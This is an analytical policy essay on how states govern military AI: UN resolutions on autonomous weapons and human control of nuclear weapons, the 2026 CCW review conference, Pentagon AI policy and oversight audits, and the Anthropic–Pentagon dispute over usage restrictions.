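On 1 December 2025 China voted for the resolution on military AI and abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. It had done the same in 2024. One might expect the reverse, because China says it wants a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and only the second resolution pointed towards one.

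The two texts called for different things. The military AI resolution called for states to exchange views, which China could do without accepting any limit. The resolution also fit China's argument that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Once the United States had announced its opposition, voting yes made China look cooperative by comparison.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the text of Resolution 80/57, was harder for China to support. Despite its title, it refers throughout to "autonomous weapons systems" in general, while China's definition covers only weapons with five extreme characteristics. It also notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. China might have abstained because it wants a treaty on a much narrower class of weapons. It might also have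 wanted to avoid pressure on the CCW, or to keep its options open while its own programmes advance.

The abstention doesn't show which of these motives China had, but it is some evidence against the idea that China is eager for a treaty soon. The resolution was mild and non-binding, and 164 states supported it, so a government eager for a treaty would probably have voted yes. Abstaining also kept China off the list of opponents, which included the United States and Russia, and avoided a yes vote that other governments could quote if China later rejected a treaty.

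### Three days in Geneva

Resolution 80/58 set up talks that took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Experts described current uses of military AI, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year, according to Klare. China accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. By staying away, the United States avoided giving the talks its approval, but it had no representative there to respond to the accusation.

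Participants spent much of the meeting discussing what should follow it. Most states wanted a new UN process, and many suggested an open-ended working group, a body that any UN member can join. Several thought it should focus on a few practical subjects, such as confidence-building measures or how to design responsible systems.

Russia had voted against holding the talks but attended them, repeated its demand for consensus and proposed the Disarmament Commission as the place for any further dialogue. Just Security suggests this proposal may have been mischievous, because the United States had just prevented the Commission from discussing emerging technologies. However, Russia had already suggested the Commission when explaining its vote in November 2025, as had Belarus. Russia was probably more interested in the Commission's consensus rule than in embarrassing the United States.

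The sponsors could offer Russia and the United States a working group that decides by consensus. Just Security suggests this might make both more willing to take part, since they could block anything that crossed their red lines. The offer would make more sense for confidence-building measures than for limits on weapons. States take confidence-building measures voluntarily anyway, so the other participants would lose little by allowing a veto over a list of recommended measures. A veto over limits on weapons would probably lead to the same deadlock as in the CCW.

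The choice was harder because the First Committee meets in October and the CCW's review conference was not due until November. Launching a new process in October might have weakened the CCW's expert group just before the conference decided its future, but waiting would have lost time. Diplomats also had to consider how many meetings they could attend. A large foreign ministry can send separate teams to the CCW, REAIM and a new working group, but a small one may have two or three people for all disarmament issues. Adding forums to make the talks more inclusive can therefore increase the influence of the states that are already strongest.

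### A forum that decides nothing

In October 2026 UNIDIR announced another initiative on military AI, which would bring together governments, companies and researchers. It would be part of a centre on AI, peace and security that the institute had opened in June. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the initiative as the first international forum for key players on the issue, but that overlooks the REAIM summits. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The centre also planned to work on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

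Geiss said that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States rejects UN control over AI and Russia rejects new rules, yet both have helped to pay for a UN centre on the subject. A research institute cannot adopt a resolution or open treaty negotiations, so funding one does not commit either state to anything. The funding also gives them some contact with a discussion that will continue with or without them.

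Such a forum may still help officials who cannot negotiate with one another in public to compare testing methods or discuss accidents, and governments are more likely to speak frankly if nobody will vote on what they say. But attending or funding it is poor evidence that a state is exercising restraint.

### The 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty clearly grew before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A year later, more than 70 supported doing so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the conference, nearly 100 backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). These counts measure slightly different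 positions.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates by video in November 2026 to move towards negotiating "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023, he had called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. After a night of bargaining, the conference settled on 21 November for the weaker mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), another Associated Press report, says that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

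Nearly 100 countries, about three quarters of the CCW's membership, supported negotiations, and they would have won easily under the General Assembly's rules. Because the CCW decides by consensus, their numbers could only make a refusal more embarrassing, and the governments that refused were willing to accept that. The supporters did get two more years of work on a text with the major powers still present, but their opponents could develop the weapons during that time without new rules.

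States that tire of seeking consensus in one forum can take their text to another. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments in August that they would have other procedural options if the conference could not agree on a mandate. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text in 2013, its sponsors took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within days. The treaty had 117 parties by late 2025, but Russia and India have never joined, the United States signed without ratifying, and Iran still objects that the treaty was not adopted by consensus.

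A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably have a similar membership. It would bind many states that might buy such weapons but few of the leading producers. It could also create a stigma that affects states outside it, as the ban on landmines did. Many governments that want a treaty have so far stayed with the CCW because they hope to bind those producers as well. The 15 states for which Britain spoke have ruled out moving to another forum, so a breakaway process might begin without several important American allies.

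### What a yes costs

The four operative paragraphs of Resolution 80/57 underline the need for a broad approach, stress the urgency of the problem, call on the CCW's parties to keep working and put the subject on the next year's agenda. None calls for changes to any state's armed forces. A government with no advanced weapons programme gives up almost nothing by voting yes, whether or not it would hold back if it had one, so its vote is weak evidence that it would.

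Voting for the resolution sometimes has disadvantages. Autonomous drones are becoming cheap enough for small armies to buy, so a government that votes for a process leading to a ban may be giving up a weapon it could afford in ten years. Since 2025, a yes vote has also meant disagreeing with the United States, which matters more to some countries than the text does. But both disadvantages are small or distant, because the resolution does not ban anything and most other states voted for it too.

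Supporters of a treaty have a good answer to this, because their case does not depend on states giving something up when they vote. Stop Killer Robots argued that the first resolution showed states see a need for action and brought the issue to all UN members' attention. More than 60 of those members do not belong to the CCW and have no say in its decisions, so the Assembly is the only UN body where they can vote on the subject. Many would also be more likely to face autonomous weapons than to use them, so it would be odd to discount their opinion just because they have nothing to give up.

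UN votes on autonomous weapons are good evidence that most governments want international rules on them, but weak evidence that any particular government would restrain itself. The two are easy to confuse when campaigners and journalists report only the vote total.

Six of the 13 states that voted against Resolution 80/57 or abstained had the most to lose, because they are among the world's main producers of military drones: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Türkiye and the United States. Some other countries with advanced arms industries supported it, but Britain, South Korea and Sweden insisted on a forum where they could block the result. Brazil and Belgium, which have smaller arms industries, went further and proposed negotiations at the review conference. Their proposal is better evidence of sincerity than a vote, because it could have led to talks on limiting products that their own companies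 might want to sell.

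## The same promise in different forms: human control of nuclear weapons

Most nuclear-armed governments have said that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists such statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not from the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea. Yet when the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 on a resolution calling for human control, none of the nine voted in favour. They disagreed more about how much the promise should cover and who should ask for it than about the basic idea.

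### From the first warning to the launch

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, software and analysts interpret them, and advisers brief the leader. Communications networks then carry any launch order to the crews. Armed forces call this whole system nuclear command, control and communications, and they could use AI in any part of it.

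A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons covers only the leader's choice. A government could keep it while software interpreted the radar data, estimated the chance that an attack was real and ranked the possible responses. The leader might then have only a machine's account of what was happening. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The decision to launch was not his to make, so such a promise would not require a human in his role.

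Even an accurate warning system can mislead people about an event as rare as a nuclear attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. An officer who knew only that the system was right on 99.99 per cent of days might well assume that an alarm meant an attack.

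The main versions of the promise cover different parts of this process.

| Date | Text | What humans should control | Nuclear-armed supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Joint paper for a treaty conference | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | United States, Britain, France |
| Feb 2023 | Draft Political Declaration | The same actions | United States |
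| Sep 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | The same actions | United States, Britain, France, Pakistan |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States, China |
| Dec 2025 | Resolution 80/23 | "Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | None |

### Three allies and an American draft

In January 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain promised in June 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That August, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control of nuclear weapons in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

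The three allies worded their promise broadly, since "informing" a decision includes interpreting warnings and "executing" it includes sending the order. But they limited the promise to "critical" actions, which they did not define. In October 2022 the US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. The Pentagon had defined that phrase for weapons that need a person to select and authorise each target. Its meaning is less clear when software sorts through satellite images.

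The United States then included the promise in its February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration, but the final text in November left it out. One possible reason is that some governments that reject nuclear weapons altogether did not want to sign a text about managing their use. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all endorsed the final text, belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) later showed the same concern at the UN, supporting human control but "not as a license for any use or threat of use". But the Seoul text contained the clause and still attracted 61 endorsers, so few governments can have found it unacceptable.

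Washington may also have thought the five recognised nuclear powers (the P5) were a better group to address the subject. In 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department invited China and Russia to match the allies' promise, saying this would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Even after dropping the clause, the United States kept repeating the promise elsewhere.

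### What China refused in Seoul and accepted from Biden

The Seoul text of September 2024 called human control of actions related to the use of nuclear weapons "especially crucial". China did not endorse the text, and Just Security cites this language as the main reason. On 16 November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden issued a joint statement in favour of keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

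China may have objected to the scope of the Seoul clause. The statement with Biden does not mention informing or executing a decision, so it leaves China free to automate much of its warning and communications systems. A country that fears a surprise attack on its fairly small arsenal might want software that detects missiles sooner, without having to debate with other states whether each use of it was "critical".

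The forum also changed between September and November. The Seoul clause repeated a formula that three Western nuclear powers had written and an American official had publicly asked China to match. Endorsing it at a summit hosted by an American ally would have looked like giving in. Xi made the November promise jointly with Biden and appeared as the leader of an equal power. Because the wording changed too, the two decisions cannot show which change mattered more to China.

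Pakistan endorsed the broad clause in Seoul. It also told the UN that it supported human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It then abstained on the 2025 resolution, which went further than the Seoul text. Since the Seoul clause already covered more than the launch decision, Pakistan's objection cannot have been to every promise that did so.

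### What Mexico asked the General Assembly to demand

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. Its delegate introduced the draft in October and stressed that the resolution would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Klare describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with the issue. He notes experts' warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to a hasty launch.

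In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly:

- demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons;
- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
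- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums;
- puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

The first of these covers more than the allies' promise. For example, if software reroutes messages around a damaged satellite within a fraction of a second, the allies could say that this is not a critical action, or that a human supervises it in general. The resolution would require humans to control and oversee the software because it is plainly part of the communications system, though the text does not specify how closely.

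Mexico also quoted the nuclear powers. The preamble notes the statement by China and the United States and the broader promise by France and Britain, and urges others to make "similar explicit declarations". This resembles the rhetorical entrapment that Schimmelfennig described in the European Union, but it won no votes from nuclear-armed states.

The Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

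### Objections to the text and to the forum

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, told the First Committee that the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence it repeated the three countries' 2022 promise. The complaint is accurate, because the resolution welcomes AI mainly as a tool for disarmament and verifying it. AI might also make nuclear war less likely by comparing data from several sensors and exposing a false alarm.

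Other governments raised similar points but voted differently. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, though it too thought the text should say more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. Switzerland also criticised the resolution for not considering what human control requires in the nuclear field and for mixing general digital faults with problems specific to AI. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition, and complained that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back" on the result. An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records all three explanations.

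A government that objected only to the missing benefits could therefore have abstained, like Japan, or voted yes, like Switzerland. The three allies voted no, which suggests they had another objection. They may not have wanted a large majority of states without nuclear weapons to make demands about how they run their arsenals. In the same statement, they rejected any argument that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary international law, so they were thinking about precedents.

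A second vote that day helps narrow down the reasons. Britain and France voted for Resolution 80/58, the general text on military AI that led to the Geneva talks. They were evidently willing to discuss military AI at the UN, so their objection was to the nuclear text itself or to discussing nuclear weapons there. China also voted for the general resolution but abstained on the nuclear one. The United States and Russia opposed both, and their votes on the nuclear text may simply reflect their wider opposition to new UN work on military AI.

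The Assembly also voted separately on the paragraph that put the subject on the next year's agenda. According to Reaching Critical Will, 104 states voted in favour, eight voted against and 44 abstained, almost the same opposition as to the whole resolution. The paragraph does not mention the benefits of AI or impose any controls, so some governments probably objected to discussing the subject at all. But the totals do not show which governments these were, and delegations that dislike a resolution often vote the same way on each of its paragraphs.

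The American delegate told the committee that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for avoiding serious arms control. This is a reasonable complaint about nuclear diplomacy in general, but a less convincing reason to oppose a text that created no conference or working group and largely asked the United States to do what it had already promised.

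### New promises in 2026

The nuclear powers kept making the promise in their own words. In its report for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February that decisions about nuclear weapons would "remain under human control". Even so, the Arms Control Association found in July that the major nuclear-armed states had no agreed guidelines on using AI in nuclear operations and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

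The United States and China have since moved a little closer to such a discussion. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

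Taken literally, this goes far beyond nuclear weapons and would cover an air strike on a single truck. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who approves whatever the software proposes is still involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a later text used that term only for machines that outperform humans at everything, it could exclude most of the software that armies use.

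At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), published by 95.5 WSB. The parties had already renounced nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing more by making this appeal.

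### Whether the promise costs anything

Few leaders would want to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. A promise to keep humans in control would most constrain a government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike, because it might want weapons that retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible after such an attack, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to release the launch order. If the Soviet leadership kept people in that system at the height of the Cold War, most governments probably give up little by promising to do the same.

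A government gives up more under the broader version, because AI could be very useful for interpreting warnings. But the words "involvement" and "critical" still allow it to use AI this way, provided that someone reviews the results. A state that wants no limits on its other weapons can make either version of the promise almost as easily as a restrained state can, so the promise is poor evidence of how a government will use AI in drones or targeting.

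The promise does better on some of the other tests. It is specific about the most extreme case, since a system that launched a missile without a human order would break every version of it. It is unusually consistent across governments. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about REAIM and the UN's role in AI, but both kept this promise, and Britain repeated it after a change of government in 2024. It has been much less consistent across forums, but most refusals came from governments that affirmed the principle elsewhere.

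In the United States the promise also has some basis in law. Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration will outlast a speech or a policy review. But the principle applies to carrying out the decision, so it would not stop the armed forces from relying on software to interpret a warning.

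Outsiders have almost no way to observe whether a state keeps this promise, because nuclear command systems are among its most closely guarded secrets. The published policies that the Assembly requested would help a little by giving other governments something definite to ask about, but they would not reveal what the software does.

### How a cheap promise could still reduce danger

Nuclear rivals have a common interest in avoiding a war started by a software fault. Their situation is closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather keep humans in charge if it believed the other was doing so. A government that suspects its rival's missiles would launch automatically on a false alarm might put its own forces on higher alert or automate its own response. A believable denial would remove one reason to do either.

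There is some reason to believe such a denial even without inspections. A government that automated its retaliation to deter an attack would want its enemies to know, since a secret system cannot deter anyone. The argument is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. A government might build such a system to reassure its own commanders that they could retaliate, which would reduce the pressure to launch early in a crisis.

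The promise can also help inside a government. An officer who thinks a proposed system gives people too small a role can point to a commitment the president has made to a rival. The promise also gives American and Chinese officials a shared principle for discussing practical questions, such as whether a person must check an AI warning against a second, independent sensor before it reaches the leader.

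That kind of detail matters because AI is probably more likely to rush or mislead the leaders who decide on a launch than to launch missiles by itself. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the December conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. A president who has five minutes to respond to a mistaken warning issued with high confidence still makes the decision, and so keeps the promise that Biden and Xi made. The broader versions of the promise come closer to addressing this problem because they cover the information behind the decision, but none sets a minimum time for people to examine it.

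## Whether conduct follows the statements

Nobody can observe how an army would have acted without an ethics statement, so evidence that the statement changed its behaviour is always indirect. The strongest evidence would be a dated internal order that cancels a weapon or tightens a procedure and cites the statement as the reason. A reform that a ministry had resisted but adopted after the endorsement is weaker evidence, though still useful. A policy that predates the endorsement is not evidence that the endorsement had an effect, although it may show that the government means what it says.

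### Why the effect is hard to see

States that already follow a text are more likely to endorse it, which can make the text look more effective than it is. Suppose 60 states endorse a text and 130 do not. Three years later, 30 of the endorsers (50 per cent) and 25 of the others (19 per cent) have a military AI policy, but 24 of those endorsers and five of the others already had one when the text came out. Of the states that started without a policy, six of the 36 endorsers (17 per cent) and 20 of the 125 others (16 per cent) have since written one, so the endorsement made almost no difference.

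Political scientists have debated the same problem with treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments mostly complied with it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these states had differed from the rest before they signed, and that this difference explained much of the apparent effect.

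Secrecy makes it harder to check whether conduct follows the statements. In September 2023 the Pentagon was still refusing to discuss reviews of particular weapons under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore could not tell whether a review had stopped a dangerous drone or no review had taken place. The press reports leaked failures but not quietly cancelled projects, so the public record can make an army look worse than it is. Ministries also announce new policies more readily than they admit to ignoring old ones, which can make an army look better than it is.

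### Policies before and after endorsement

Several governments that endorsed the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 have since published new military AI policies, but most of these build on earlier work.

| State | Before endorsing | After endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethical principles (2020), plan for carrying them out (2022), revised directive (January 2023) | New AI strategy and an order to rewrite the directive (2026) |
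| Britain | Defence AI strategy and ethical principles (June 2022) | Internal rules on dependable AI, with senior officers responsible for applying them (November 2024) |
| Canada | NATO's shared principles (2021) | Defence AI strategy (2024) |
| Japan | No general policy on AI for its armed forces | Basic policy (July 2024), guidelines for reviewing new equipment (June 2025) |

Britain's 2024 rules put its own 2022 principles into practice, so it would probably have written them without the Declaration. The Declaration is more likely to have influenced Japan. Japan's 2025 guidelines sort AI equipment by risk and send the riskier projects to a legal and policy review, which should reject any weapon that would kill without human involvement. That is close to what the Declaration's drafters hoped other states would do. But Japan had already told the CCW experts in 2019 that it did not intend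 to develop such weapons, and a ministry about to buy much more AI needed some procedure for it. The timing is consistent with the Declaration having influenced Japan, but does not prove that it did.

Many of the states that had most to gain from the Declaration publish little about their armed forces. The evidence is much better for the United States, because Congress's auditors publish their findings, but the Declaration was less likely to change practice there than in any other country.

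### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The order is in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not do quite what its users want.

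Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy rather than a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, though there is no public evidence that it has. The Political Declaration would not clearly forbid a waiver, since it has no rule about them and the directive has always had its own waiver provision. The 30-day target is harder to reconcile with the Declaration's commitment to rigorous testing. The Pentagon could meet both by testing faster, or by releasing new models first for office work, but Hegseth told his staff to measure speed and did not set a comparable target for safety.

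Hegseth also changed what "responsible AI" means. In 2020 the term described duties of the Pentagon's own staff, such as exercising care and keeping systems auditable. Under the responsible AI heading of his 2026 memorandum, he called for models without ideological "tuning" and without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. The 2020 principles have not been rescinded, but Hegseth also directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing policy into line with the new approach.

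### A directive due for rewriting

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. No new version seems to have become public since, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

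Trump's memorandum still includes safety requirements. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", requires rigorous testing, and holds commanders accountable. It has clear counterparts to two of the Pentagon's five principles, "reliable" and "governable", but not to "traceable", the principle that lets staff audit a system's methods and data.

The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum and its guidance. That guidance had prohibited several uses of AI, including removing the human from decisions critical to a nuclear launch. The Trump administration still promises other governments that it will keep a human in those decisions, but it has withdrawn one of the domestic rules behind that promise.

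The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. An annual review makes sense for software that changes quickly. It also gives each set of officials a regular chance to loosen the rules a little, and gives other governments less reason to treat the current text as lasting.

Some of the pressure to keep the safeguards comes from concern for American troops. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the "compressed" timetable. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire, and that if an accident harmed civilians in a host country, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. An enemy might also manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such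 an accident. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. These concerns give a government good reason to restrain itself even if it has never endorsed an international text.

A Senate committee has approved provisions on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. They would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, though the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If Congress passes the provisions, they will bind later administrations more firmly than the Declaration or the directive has.

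Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, its planners had a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

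### Seven empty posts

The office responsible for putting the Pentagon's AI principles into practice had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials did not expect to fill the rest soon, because the Pentagon was restructuring its AI office after moving it from the deputy secretary to the research and engineering chief in August 2025. Andrew Mapes, one of the AI office's leaders, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped it work much faster. It may now deliver AI faster, but that does not address the shortage of staff to oversee it.

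*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines a 2022 plan that divided the Pentagon's work on responsible AI into 64 tasks. By April 2026, the Pentagon had finished 35 of them, or 55 per cent. It had aimed to finish 56 per cent by the end of the 2024 fiscal year and 76 per cent a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It was therefore still short of the first target more than a year and a half after the deadline. The Pentagon also had no measure of whether the finished tasks had made any system more trustworthy.

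Some of this began before the new administration. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* services and governance found that the office was already late with its policy and its plan for adopting AI. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the armed forces stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, and resumed in August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials had trouble learning from other services' practices during the gap, while they were building their own oversight. So the United States was falling behind on its principles while its diplomats were asking other countries to adopt them.

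GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, so the answers are only examples, but we can compare them with what the United States promised in the Declaration.

| Promise in the Declaration | What respondents told GAO | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | Nine of ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to | No |
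| Implement the principles | Four said no requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Unclear, as the Declaration sets no deadline |
| Test systems throughout their lives | Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs | Unclear, as monitoring is only an example of what a state might do |
| Let defence staff audit methods and data | The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency | Probably, if it fielded such a model without getting the missing information |

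EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) provides the details on monitoring and the four unmatched systems. The promise about auditing has the fewest qualifiers, so it is the easiest to break. A government buying commercial models may also find it the hardest to keep, because suppliers guard their training data and methods.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. Congress had asked for the audit, and the auditors could judge the Pentagon by its own published plan, so GAO did not need the Declaration to reach these findings.

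### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under terms that restricted some military uses. By early 2026 the company had agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

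Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

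The government has a serious argument that a supplier able to forbid some military operations takes part of the decision away from the elected leaders and commanders who answer for them. The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could alter each new version of Claude before delivering it. Trump's June memorandum made this concern general policy, requiring that no company be able, without government approval, to disable or materially change a system the forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

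Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on classified systems. It also argued that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

None of this clearly breaches the Declaration, which does not require a state to accept a supplier's limits. US policy has never banned autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was asking for more restraint than the government had promised anyone. But the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude in ways its designers never intended. That fits poorly with the Declaration's measure on well-defined uses, which the State Department had defended as a way to stop countries from using AI like this. The Pentagon could still, however, test the model and define its uses before exercising that right.

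The dispute is more informative than a signature because the government gave up a leading supplier over it. If the government had been sure it would never put Claude in an autonomous weapon, it could have accepted that restriction and kept the supplier. Its refusal is therefore some evidence that it wants to keep the option. But it could also have refused purely on principle, to stop companies from setting conditions on the armed forces, and there isn't enough on the public record to tell which motive it had.

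### Targeting software in Gaza

Statements about care and human judgement matter most in war, and four states at war had made different commitments before using AI in combat.

| State | Texts it had accepted | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | CCW guiding principles (2019), Political Declaration (by 2025) | Endorsed the Declaration after most of the reported conduct in Gaza |
| Ukraine | CCW principles, Political Declaration (by March 2024), A Coruña text (2026) | Endorsed while already at war |
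| Russia | CCW principles | Accepted before its full-scale invasion in 2022 |
| United States | CCW principles, Call to Action, Political Declaration, Seoul text | Accepted before the 2026 operations against Iran |

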